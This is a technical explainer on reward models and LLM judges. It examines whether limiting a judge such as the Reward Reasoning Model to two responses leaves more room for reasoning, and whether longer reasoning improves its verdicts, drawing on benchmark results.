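# Judging Two Responses at a Time: Pairwise Input and Room for Reasoning in Reward Models

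## What does a reward model read, and what does it produce?

A reward model rates or compares another model's responses so that developers can select or reinforce the better ones. The other model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece and can give many different answers to the same query. Developers can check some answers automatically, by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a stored solution. No such check exists for most summaries, explanations or pieces of advice, so developers use a reward model instead of having a person read every response.

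In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort the uses of reward models into three groups. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses to a query and the reward model picks the one to keep; the responding model does not change. In data curation, the reward model labels or filters responses that developers later use as training material. In reinforcement learning, the reward model assigns a reward to each answer the responding model generates, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Best-of-N selection needs only a winner, while reinforcement learning usually needs a number for every response.

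### A number or a written verdict

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. To build a scalar reward model, engineers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The model reads a query and a response and returns a score, such as 1.7, without writing anything. A generative reward model keeps the original layer and writes its judgment as text, and a short program then extracts the score or choice. A language model used this way is commonly called a "judge".

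A generative reward model can answer without reasoning first. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, built one that reads two responses and writes a single letter, A or B. A reasoning judge writes an analysis, which may be thousands of words long, before it gives its verdict. There are also hybrids, such as CLoud, which writes a critique and then passes it to a separate output layer that produces a number.

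Scalar models take much less compute to run, which is a serious advantage in reinforcement learning, where the reward model must score a very large number of responses. But a scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge can write a different analysis on each attempt, and a vote over several attempts can be more accurate than any one of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, though they concede that the slowness of generative models hinders their large-scale use in training.

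It isn't clear whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate in general. Wang and colleagues trained one of each on the same preference data, then tested them on 1,000 held-out examples from the same collection and 3,000 from RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The scalar model did better on the held-out examples, and the generative model did better on RewardBench. They call the result preliminary, and their generative model wrote no reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning would add.

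### Tokens and the two limits on them

Language models read and write tokens, which are short units of text. A common word is often one token, and a rare word may take several. Reasoning tokens are the ones a judge writes while working towards its verdict. Two limits apply to a single call.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. The output budget is the largest number of tokens the model may write in that call. For a judge, the input consists of instructions, the query and the candidate responses, and the output consists of the reasoning and the verdict. If the window is W tokens, the output budget B and the input I, then the judge has room to write

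$$\min(B,\; W - I)$$

tokens. A longer input reduces this room only when W − I falls below B.

In current commercial models, the output limit can be far smaller than the context window. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the models with a one-million-token window can write at most 128,000 tokens per request. The input therefore reduces the space for output only once it passes 872,000 tokens. In a model with a small window, a much shorter input would reduce that space.

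Exceeding the two limits also has different effects. When the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's system rejects the request. When the output reaches its cap, the model stops mid-response. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, because hidden reasoning tokens count towards the cap. The guide puts typical reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and recommends setting aside at least 25,000 for reasoning and answer together when first experimenting. A judge that reaches the cap during its analysis returns no verdict, since the verdict comes last.

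### One response, two, or many

A developer who sets up a judge has to decide how many responses it reads in one call. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response and scores it. In pairwise comparison, it reads two and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it reads three or more and scores them or picks the best.

Suppose a user asks how many minutes there are in a day, and a model produces three candidate responses:

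- A: "1,440."
- B: "A day has 24 hours of 60 minutes, and 24 × 60 = 1,440."
- C: "A day has 24 hours of 60 minutes, and 24 × 60 = 1,400."

The table shows how each format would present them to a judge, with invented verdicts.

| Format | What the judge reads in one call | Calls that cover all three | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one response | A; B; C | 8; 9; 2 |
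| Pairwise | The query and two responses | A with B; A with C; B with C | B; A; B |
| Listwise | The query and all three responses | A, B and C together | "B is best", or the scores 8, 9 and 2 |

A pointwise judge reading C has to do the multiplication to catch the slip, because nothing else in the input suggests that 1,400 is wrong. When a pairwise judge reads B with C, the single digit that differs between them shows where to look. A and B are both correct, so a pairwise judge that may not declare a tie has to choose between them on style.

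The last row of the table also shows that the form of the verdict is a separate decision. A listwise judge can read the same three responses and produce either one choice or three scores. Papers often blur this by using "pointwise" and "pairwise" to describe the output rather than the input. The survey by Liu and colleagues classifies reward models by output format, and DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* defines a pairwise model as one that selects a single best response from all the candidates, usually two but possibly more.

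### Trained on pairs, used on single responses

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is a standard basis for training scalar reward models. It turns two scores into a probability. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

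where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95.

Training starts from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The model scores the two responses separately, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the marked response. The penalty is about 0.31 if the marked response scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these penalties.

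So a Bradley-Terry reward model needs pairs only during training. It computes $r_A$ from the query and A alone, so after training it can score any single response. Its input is therefore pointwise, but training on pairs makes its scores relative. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 2 means nothing without another score to compare it with.

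The letter-writing judge of Wang and colleagues uses nearly the same mathematics as a Bradley-Terry model, but it reads both responses together. Before writing its letter, the model computes one internal value, $z_1$, for "the first response is better" and another, $z_2$, for "the second is better". With only two options, the probability of choosing the first is $\sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, the same logistic function as before. Wang and colleagues train the model with label smoothing, which assigns a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong letter, and they show that the resulting penalty equals the Bradley-Terry penalty plus the term $\varepsilon(z_1 - z_2)$. However, each value depends on both responses, so changing the second response can change $z_1$, whereas in a Bradley-Terry model $r_A$ stays the same whatever A is compared with.

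### Called pointwise, able to read many

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, creates the opposite confusion. They call it pointwise because it gives each response its own score, a whole number from 1 to 10, but it can take one, two or many responses in the same input. Its prompt contains all the responses, along with instructions to state criteria and weights for the query, write an analysis comparing the responses, and give the scores in order on the last line. For the minutes query, that line might read "8, 9, 2".

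This is listwise judging when the input contains three or more responses. Each response gets its own score, but the scores aren't independent, because the judge has compared A with B and C before it writes A's score and might have scored A differently alongside other responses. The same researchers also trained a comparison model on a very similar prompt that ends by asking for the number of the best response instead of a score for each.

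The Reward Reasoning Model, which Guo and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), is pairwise in both input and output. It reads exactly two responses, reasons in text, and names one winner, with no ties.

### Why preference data come in pairs

The usual explanation is that a comparison needs no shared scale. Two people may give the same response a 7 and a 5 out of 10, and each may grade more harshly in the afternoon than in the morning, but both can still judge B better than C at either time. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) traces the idea to psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment.

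They also give some evidence that comparison helps when the judge is a language model. In their own tests on medical licensing questions, comparing questions in pairs gave better estimates of difficulty than rating each one separately. They report a similar result from Raina and Gales (2024), who had ChatGPT-3.5 judge the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty, compared with 0.183 for its direct ratings. Both results concern language models judging exam questions, so they only indirectly support the claim about people choosing between responses.

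Developers also use pairs because they are convenient to produce. When a query has a checkable answer, developers can generate several responses and pair a correct one with an incorrect one, without any human labeller. The DeepSeek researchers made some of their training data this way from mathematics problems. Some preference datasets instead record absolute ratings, and a scalar model can train directly on these by learning to predict the rating.

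A judge that reads two responses in one input can show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its position rather than its content. If the judge prefers whichever response comes first, we learn nothing about the two answers from its verdicts. Wang and colleagues counter the bias by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, while the DeepSeek team shuffles the responses before each of several attempts.

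### Learning from a group of responses

Many of the experiments with reasoning judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each query and rewards each response relative to the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If three responses in a group of four earn +1 and the fourth earns −1, the results are about +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth.

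Developers can use GRPO to train the judge or the model that answers users' queries. When they train the judge, the "responses" are its written verdicts, and the reward depends on whether each verdict matches the known preference. When they train the answering model, the judge supplies the rewards. This second use requires a number for every response in the group, but a pairwise judge only picks a winner from each pair, so developers must first convert its verdicts into numbers.

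## Why would limiting a judge to two responses leave more room for reasoning?

The Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) receives a prompt containing instructions, a query, and two responses under the headings "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues adapted the instructions, which are fewer than 300 words long, from RewardBench's code repository. Under these instructions, the judge must first check whether each response does precisely what the user requested, and then consider helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. If the query is harmful, safety takes priority. The judge must also ignore the order and length of the responses, and may not declare a tie by calling both good or both bad.

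RRM writes its thinking first, then a marker that closes it, then a short text ending in its choice, "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2", inside a LaTeX box command that a program can easily find. Guo and colleagues found that on RewardBench, these closing texts were all under 100 tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version, RRM-32B, so almost everything RRM writes is reasoning.

The model card for *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a complete judgment. The query is "How do I detail a car?", the first response is a short paragraph, and the second is a long step-by-step guide. RRM's thinking is about 270 words. It restates the question, discusses the first response in about 60 words and the second in about 80, weighs them against the instructions, and picks the guide. RRM then gives one sentence of explanation and the verdict, although the instructions call for the verdict alone.

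### How RRM learned to reason

Guo and colleagues had no collection of well-reasoned judgments for the judge to imitate, so they trained it with reinforcement learning. The judge receives +1 if it picks the response that the training data mark as better, and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the judge can write as much or as little as helps it reach the right verdict. An output with no verdict also receives −1, so reasoning that runs past the output limit before reaching a verdict is penalized as much as a wrong choice.

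Guo and colleagues started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its own R1 model, so the models already reasoned at length before answering. They then trained these models with GRPO, the group-based method described above, sampling 16 judgments of each pair. If all 16 are correct, none scores above the group's average, and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

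The training data consist of about 420,000 pairs. About 80,000 come from Skywork-Reward, a preference collection, and another 80,000 from Tülu 3, an open collection of post-training data. The researchers made a further 80,000 by taking queries from Tülu 3, having a small model generate two responses to each, and having GPT-4o pick the better one. The remaining 180,000 come from other sources, mainly questions with checkable answers, for which the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

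The small models that generated these responses also reason before they answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before using the responses. Otherwise, a single response could have run to thousands of tokens. This was already one way of keeping the judge's input short, separate from limiting the number of responses.

### One sentence of explanation

*Reward Reasoning Model* explains in one sentence why the judge reads two responses: its input is "restricted to exactly two candidate responses, thereby reserving output length capacity for reward reasoning". The paper doesn't elaborate, but two mechanisms could make this true.

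Responses and reasoning share the context window, so every token of input is a token that the judge can't write. A judge that discusses every response also has to divide its output among them. Suppose the window holds W tokens, the query and instructions take q, each of n responses takes L, and the verdict takes v. The room for reasoning, R, and the share of it that each response gets are

$$R(n) = W - q - nL - v, \qquad \frac{R(n)}{n} = \frac{W - q - v}{n} - L$$

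Each added response takes L tokens from the total available for reasoning, and the judge must split what remains among more responses. The reasoning tokens per response therefore fall much faster than the total.

The even split is a simplification. A judge may dismiss an obviously bad response in one sentence. On a mathematics problem, it may work out the answer once and check every response against it. But a judge that compares every pair of n responses must write n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, a number that grows faster than n.

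### A worked example

Guo and colleagues trained RRM with at most 4,096 tokens for the prompt and 8,192 for the output, or 12,288 in total. The table treats this total as one shared window and leaves out the short verdict. It assumes 600 tokens for the query and instructions and 1,500 for each response, about the length of a long worked solution.

| Responses | Input tokens | Within the 4,096 prompt limit? | Room for reasoning in a 12,288 window | Room per response |
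|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | Yes | 10,188 | 10,188 |
| 2 | 3,600 | Yes | 8,688 | 4,344 |
| 3 | 5,100 | No | 7,188 | 2,396 |
| 4 | 6,600 | No | 5,688 | 1,422 |
| 7 | 11,100 | No | 1,188 | 170 |
| 8 | 12,600 | No | Does not fit | – |

RRM's prompt limit has room for two responses but not three. In the shared window, going from two responses to four reduces the room for discussing each one from 4,344 tokens to 1,422. Most of that loss in this example, 2,172 tokens, comes from splitting the same 8,688 tokens four ways instead of two. The other 750 tokens, about a quarter of the loss, come from the space that the additional responses occupy. The loss is greater if the judge compares every response with every other, because two responses need one comparison and four need six. The room per comparison then drops from 8,688 tokens to 948.

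The same arithmetic favours one response over two. A judge that reads a single response has 10,188 tokens for it, more than twice what each response gets in a pair. Saving room for reasoning can therefore explain why a judge should read two responses rather than four, but not why it should read two rather than one. Reading two makes sense only if the second response adds enough to the judgment to justify the space it takes.

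### RRM's two limits were separate

The table assumes that input and output share 12,288 tokens, but in RRM's training the researchers limited the prompt to 4,096 tokens and the output to 8,192 separately. A shorter prompt therefore did not allow a longer output. A prompt with one 1,500-token response would have used only 2,100 tokens, and the judge could still have written at most 8,192.

In the earlier formula, min(B, W − I), the output budget B always set the limit, provided the model's window held at least 12,288 tokens. Removing a response from RRM's input therefore did not, by itself, lengthen its output. The example code on the model card for *Reward Reasoning Model* also caps output at 8,192 new tokens but sets no limit on the prompt. A third response wouldn't shorten the permitted reasoning there either, unless the input filled the model's whole window.

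Even when input and output have separate token limits, a judge must divide its output among the responses. With 8,192 output tokens, it has 4,096 for each of two responses, 2,048 for each of four, or 1,024 for each of eight. Whether this matters depends on how much the judge needs to write about each response.

To settle the question, one could train the same model on inputs with two, three and four responses, hold the limits fixed, and compare the length of the reasoning and the accuracy of the verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* contains no experiment that varies the number of responses in an input. The closest is a best-of-32 test in which RRM read pairs, while GPT-4o was prompted to choose the best of a set of candidates. RRM did better, but the judges are different models, so we can't tell from the result what the format contributed.

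### How much of the room RRM used

The conference slides for *Reward Reasoning Model* include the average length of RRM's thinking on the four parts of RewardBench:

| Part of RewardBench | Average thinking length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Chat | 422 |
| Chat Hard | 364 |
| Safety | 320 |
| Reasoning | 848 |

Even the highest of these averages, 848 tokens, is about a tenth of the 8,192-token output limit. If we divide it evenly, RRM wrote 424 tokens about each response, and at that rate the limit would be enough for 19 responses.

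The responses in RewardBench are short too. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, found that candidate responses average 195 tokens in RewardBench and 312 in its successor, RewardBench 2. If the query and instructions take 600 tokens, about 17 responses of 195 tokens would fit into RRM's 4,096-token prompt limit. This number is approximate because the paper used a different tokenizer from RRM's. So neither limit forced Guo and colleagues to stop at two responses on an average RewardBench query.

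Still, the slides give an average but no spread, and a judge that usually writes 500 tokens may occasionally need 10,000. There is some evidence that small reasoning judges run into output limits on harder questions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, a thinking budget of 4,000 tokens and forced it to answer when it ran out. It ran out in 63% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and in 26% of its verdicts on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice failures to follow instructions.

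On RewardBench 2, where the judge had to choose among four responses, the figure was 42%, so this judge ran out of room more often on JudgeBench's pairs than on sets of four. The questions also differ, so it isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the difficulty of the question can matter more than the number of responses. RRM's averages also suggest this. It always judged exactly two responses, yet it wrote twice as much on the Reasoning part as on Chat, and more than twice as much as on any other part.

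### Windows and output limits in 2026

Judges now in use can have far more room than RRM did in training. At the lengths in the worked example, one of Anthropic's million-token models could take 580 responses before the input cut into its 128,000 tokens of output. DeepSeek also announces a million-token context in the title of its report on DeepSeek-V4, and Chen and colleagues used a model from that family as one of their judges. With 128,000 tokens of output, a judge could write 16,000 about each of eight responses, almost four times what RRM could write about each of two.

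Some judges have much smaller windows. Two of the models Subramanian tested, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have windows of 32,000 tokens. They are decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. On 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, where the judge must read a long reference text along with the responses, d1-ultra rejected or failed 92 items and Microsoft Decision-1 failed 86. Each item contained only two responses, so limiting the input to pairs did not prevent the problem.

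A judge with a window of that size would have room for even fewer responses if it also had to reason. Reserving the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI recommends would leave about 7,000 for the input, enough for the 600-token query and four 1,500-token responses, but not five.

Long responses can fill a judge's context window even when it compares only two at a time. LongJudgeBench, a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues, has 1,944 judging tasks on long documents such as research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. The documents average about 9,250 tokens, and the scientific surveys average 28,758, so a pair of surveys averages more than 57,000 tokens, not counting the instructions. Some judgments failed because the prompt exceeded the model's window, particularly when it also included reference material and scoring criteria. Chen and colleagues counted these failures as wrong answers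 and found them concentrated in a few combinations of model, task and prompt.

The size of the context window is therefore a weak reason to limit a judge to two responses when the window holds a million tokens and the responses are of ordinary length. It can be a good reason when the window is small or the responses are whole reports, but then even two may be too many.

### The cost of long inputs in training

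Developers may keep a judge's input well below what the context window allows, because training on long sequences takes a lot of compute. RRM's training used a batch size of 128 and groups of 16. If the 128 refers to pairs, each training step involved 2,048 judgments and up to 16.8 million output tokens. Training also has to process the prompt for each judgment, so adding two 1,500-token responses to every prompt would add about 6.1 million tokens per step.

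If the developers' hardware can handle sequences of at most 12,288 tokens at an acceptable speed, then to fit four 1,500-token responses they would have to raise the prompt limit from 4,096 to 6,600 tokens and lower the output limit from 8,192 to 5,688. This is the same trade-off as in the shared window, except that the hardware sets the total.

I think this is the most plausible way to defend the sentence in *Reward Reasoning Model*, but it is a guess. Guo and colleagues don't report that memory or training time determined their limits, or how much more of either a longer prompt would have required.

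Training judges on much longer inputs is feasible. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained eight-billion-parameter judges for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens in under 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. However, their judges learned from judgments prepared in advance. In GRPO the judge has to write 16 new judgments for every pair, so we can't infer from their figure how much compute RRM's training would have needed with longer prompts.

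### Long input can weaken the judgment itself

A judge may have room for a long input and still use it poorly. Tang and colleagues created Long-RewardBench to test this. They had several models answer questions with long reference texts, then asked judges which answer was better. Their first experiments tested four judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters on questions about a single document and on artificial long reasoning tasks, with 150 items at each of seven lengths.

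With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most of the judges did well, and one was right almost every time on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning tasks, which guessing can't explain. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often failed to answer in the required format, ignored the reference text, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

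A larger window didn't solve the problem. The researchers extended a judge's window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 in two standard ways. Both improved the judge somewhat on long inputs but made it considerably worse on short ones. Their own training method did better, raising Qwen3-8B's average score on the full benchmark, which also includes ranking tasks, from 31.3 to 43.9. Random choice would score 37.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9, so even the improved judge was far from reliable.

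These were 2025 models, and the strongest judges have improved a lot since then. Subramanian tested newer judges on pairs from the same benchmark. The table shows their accuracy in percent at four input lengths. The last column also includes nine items of about 64,000 tokens, which are too few to report separately.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 216 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
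| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.6 is about as accurate at 32,000 tokens as at 4,000. Kev-4B falls from 78% to 56%, not much better than guessing, and most of the drop comes between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each column contains only 41 to 59 items, so a ten-point difference between two columns could easily be chance, but Kev-4B's drop is larger. Long input seems to be a much smaller problem for the best judges than it was in 2025, but it still makes small judges less accurate.

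Both experiments lengthened the reference text but kept the number of responses at two, so we can't determine from them how an additional response would affect the judge. The judge has to evaluate a response, not just consult it, so an additional one may distract the judge more than the same amount of reference text would, or it may help by showing what a better answer looks like.

### When the responses themselves are long

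The study by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to the question because the long text in LongJudgeBench is the text being judged. They divided each of six datasets into four groups by length and tested four strong judges on each group. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys, and for long chains of reasoning whose final answer the judge had to verify. On another set of research reports, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. On creative writing, it didn't fall with length, and some judges did better on longer pieces. So length alone is not a good predictor of a judge's accuracy.

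They also describe a case that shows how length can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long and covered a lot of general material, but only a few sentences dealt with the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. More room for reasoning would have helped only if the judge had used it to check whether the response answered the question.

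*Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, also found that reward models do much worse on long responses than their overall scores suggest, and that length affects some models differently from others. But Chen and colleagues point out that a language-model judge produced most of the benchmark's reference labels. So a reward model can be marked wrong for disagreeing with that judge, even if it is right.

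If long text weakens judgment, judges should find more errors when they read shorter pieces. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this on research agents, which search for information in many steps and then write a report. They inserted one error into a copy of an agent's work and counted a judge as correct only if it scored the original higher than the copy. The judge scored the whole record of steps or the whole report in one condition, and individual steps or passages in the other.

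Four judges were more accurate on the smaller pieces than on whole texts in all 16 comparisons, by 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.4 with a list of scoring criteria was 38.0% accurate on whole reports and 55.3% accurate on passages. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge may well give the same mark to two long documents that differ in one place. Some errors were easier to find in the whole text, such as drift from the topic, which may not be obvious from any single passage.

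Accuracy in *Time to REFLECT* was also lower when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions instead of one. We can't attribute this drop to the longer input that comes from judging many responses together, because outscoring all seven versions would be harder than outscoring one even if the judge read each version separately.

RRM has 7 to 32 billion parameters and is based on early-2025 models. For a judge like this, the cost of training and the weakness of smaller models on long inputs are better reasons to keep the prompt short than the size of the context window. But these are reasons to limit tokens, and the number of responses is only a rough proxy for the number of tokens. Four responses of RewardBench's average length take up about 780 tokens, while two of the 1,500-token responses in the worked example take up 3,000.

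## Does a judge that reasons longer judge better?

Keeping a judge's input short to leave room for reasoning makes little sense unless the reasoning improves its verdicts. Guo and colleagues tested whether it does by training a second judge, DirectJudge, from the same base models and on the same preference pairs as RRM. DirectJudge reads the same two responses but gives its verdict without reasoning first.

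The table shows each judge's scores in percent. The first five rows come from RewardBench. Its Reasoning part covers mathematics and programming, and its Chat Hard part contains pairs of responses that differ subtly. PandaLM Test measures agreement with human annotators, who also considered qualities such as clarity and formality.

| Test | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
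| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| RewardBench overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| PandaLM Test | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

On the Reasoning part of RewardBench, RRM beat DirectJudge by 10.5 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7.4 at 32 billion. At the larger size, DirectJudge got 9.1% of verdicts wrong and RRM got 1.7% wrong. RRM did not consistently improve on the other parts. The overall score averages all four parts, so RRM-32B's losses on Chat and Chat Hard cancelled most of its gains elsewhere, and it finished only 0.8 points ahead.

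Taking the majority verdict of 16 judgments raised RRM-32B to 96.1 on Chat, level with DirectJudge, but barely reduced the two largest deficits. RRM-32B reached only 81.4 on Chat Hard, and RRM-7B only 81.3 on Safety. So an occasional bad chain of reasoning doesn't explain those two deficits. They could still be due to chance in training, because the weak category differs between the two model sizes and the published scores have no margins of error.

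Reasoning may help when the judge can work out the verdict from the text, which would explain the uneven pattern. A judge can find a wrong step in a calculation by checking each step, which takes tokens. But it has to learn in training which of two accurate, polite answers annotators will prefer, and DirectJudge had the same opportunity to learn this. The PandaLM results don't fit this explanation so well, since RRM gained two to three points there on partly subjective questions.

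Differences other than reasoning length may also affect the comparison. *Reward Reasoning Model* doesn't specify whether DirectJudge learned through reinforcement learning or by imitating the correct labels. Its base models had also learned to reason at length before answering, which may make them a poor starting point for a judge that must answer at once. But the gain at 7 billion parameters didn't come from training on the researchers' pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which they left out of RRM-7B's training mixture.

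### Cutting the thinking short

Guo and colleagues also limited how long RRM could think on RewardBench. If the judge hadn't finished by the limit, they cut off its thinking and allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict, too few to continue its analysis. Accuracy rose with the limit for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them.

However, a token limit only caps how long RRM can reason. RRM's thinking averages under 1,000 tokens on every part of RewardBench, so a limit of several thousand would affect few of its judgments. The experiment shows that cutting RRM's reasoning short makes it less accurate, but we can't infer that forcing it to continue after it was ready to answer would make it more accurate.

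A fair test of whether longer reasoning improves judgment has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same pairs. Comparing a judge's long judgments with its short ones isn't enough, because judges tend to write more about harder pairs. When Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) use their judge to train another model in *Think-RM*, they even treat long reasoning as a sign of an ambiguous comparison.

### One long judgment or many short ones

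Developers can also use extra tokens to judge the same pair several times and take a vote. Guo and colleagues tried this on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), using pairs of answers to questions from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MATH (mathematics problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They presented the two answers in each pair in one random order.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Overall |
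|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B, one judgment | 66.5 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 70.3 |
| RRM-7B, five votes | 68.3 | 90.5 | 58.3 | 72.4 |
| RRM-32B, one judgment | 80.5 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 80.7 |
| RRM-32B, five votes | 81.3 | 95.4 | 68.4 | 81.7 |

Five votes used about five times as many output tokens as one and added one or two points. Voting can correct only mistakes that the judge makes in a minority of its attempts. J1-Llama-70B, another reasoning judge, scored 78.2 with 32 votes, which is lower than RRM-32B's score with a single judgment. However, the two judges differ in their base models and training.

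Think-RM provides a better comparison between long reasoning and voting. Hong and colleagues trained several judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 6,000 preference pairs. One learned from short explanations by human annotators. Another learned from short explanations that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote after it had finished thinking. Think-RM learned from QwQ's thinking itself. For each pair, the researchers sampled ten judgments from QwQ and kept the correct one with the longest reasoning. They then trained Think-RM further with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts.

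The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens it wrote per verdict. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice small errors and ignore differences in style.

| Judge | RM-Bench | Tokens | RewardBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, human explanations | 67.8 | 102 | 80.8 | 113 |
| Short, QwQ explanations | 67.5 | 401 | 78.3 | 453 |
| Short, QwQ explanations, 16 votes | 68.6 | 6,341 | 79.3 | 6,767 |
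| Think-RM before GRPO | 75.2 | 3,229 | 85.4 | 2,267 |
| Think-RM after GRPO | 75.1 | 1,799 | 86.4 | 1,423 |

On RM-Bench, the fully trained Think-RM scored 6.5 points higher than the 16-vote judge and used less than a third of the tokens. Think-RM was already ahead before reinforcement learning, so that stage can't explain the difference. A judge that misses an error in a short analysis will probably miss it again on the next attempt, but a longer analysis gives it room to work through the details and recheck points that were uncertain earlier.

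Training Think-RM with GRPO cut its output by 44% on RM-Bench with almost no change in accuracy, and on RewardBench the shorter judgments were slightly more accurate. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary. Length still seems useful in the training examples. When Hong and colleagues trained on QwQ's shortest correct reasoning instead of its longest, accuracy was lower on every benchmark.

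As with RRM, the benefit depended on the type of question. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, Think-RM scored 72.3%, compared with 59.3% for the judge trained on human explanations. On the code questions, where guessing would score 50%, it scored only 54.7%, compared with 51.9%. On HelpSteer3, a set of more ordinary human preferences, Think-RM averaged 73.3%, only slightly above the other judge's 72.0%. It was five points more accurate on code but two points less accurate on science and engineering. A second version of Think-RM, which also had to state how strongly it preferred a response, did no better on HelpSteer3 than the equivalent judge with short explanations.

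### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without visible thinking, so researchers can vary the reasoning without training two judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests three small Qwen3 models this way, using the same prompts in both modes and showing each RewardBench pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with thinking.

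| Part of RewardBench | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking raised scores on the Reasoning part by about 20 points at every model size. On Chat Hard, it raised the 4B model's score by almost 19 points but hardly helped the smallest model, which did worse than guessing with or without it. A judge apparently needs some ability before extra tokens help.

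Reasoning may partly make up for a lack of preference data, and so help less once a judge has learned from plenty of it. This would explain why the 4B model gained on Chat Hard while RRM-32B lost four points. The 4B model was compared with Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off, a general-purpose model that scored 60.1. RRM-32B was compared with DirectJudge-32B, which had learned from a large set of preference pairs and scored 85.1. Think-RM also improved on Chat Hard, scoring 77.9 against 66.0 for a judge trained on only 6,000 pairs.

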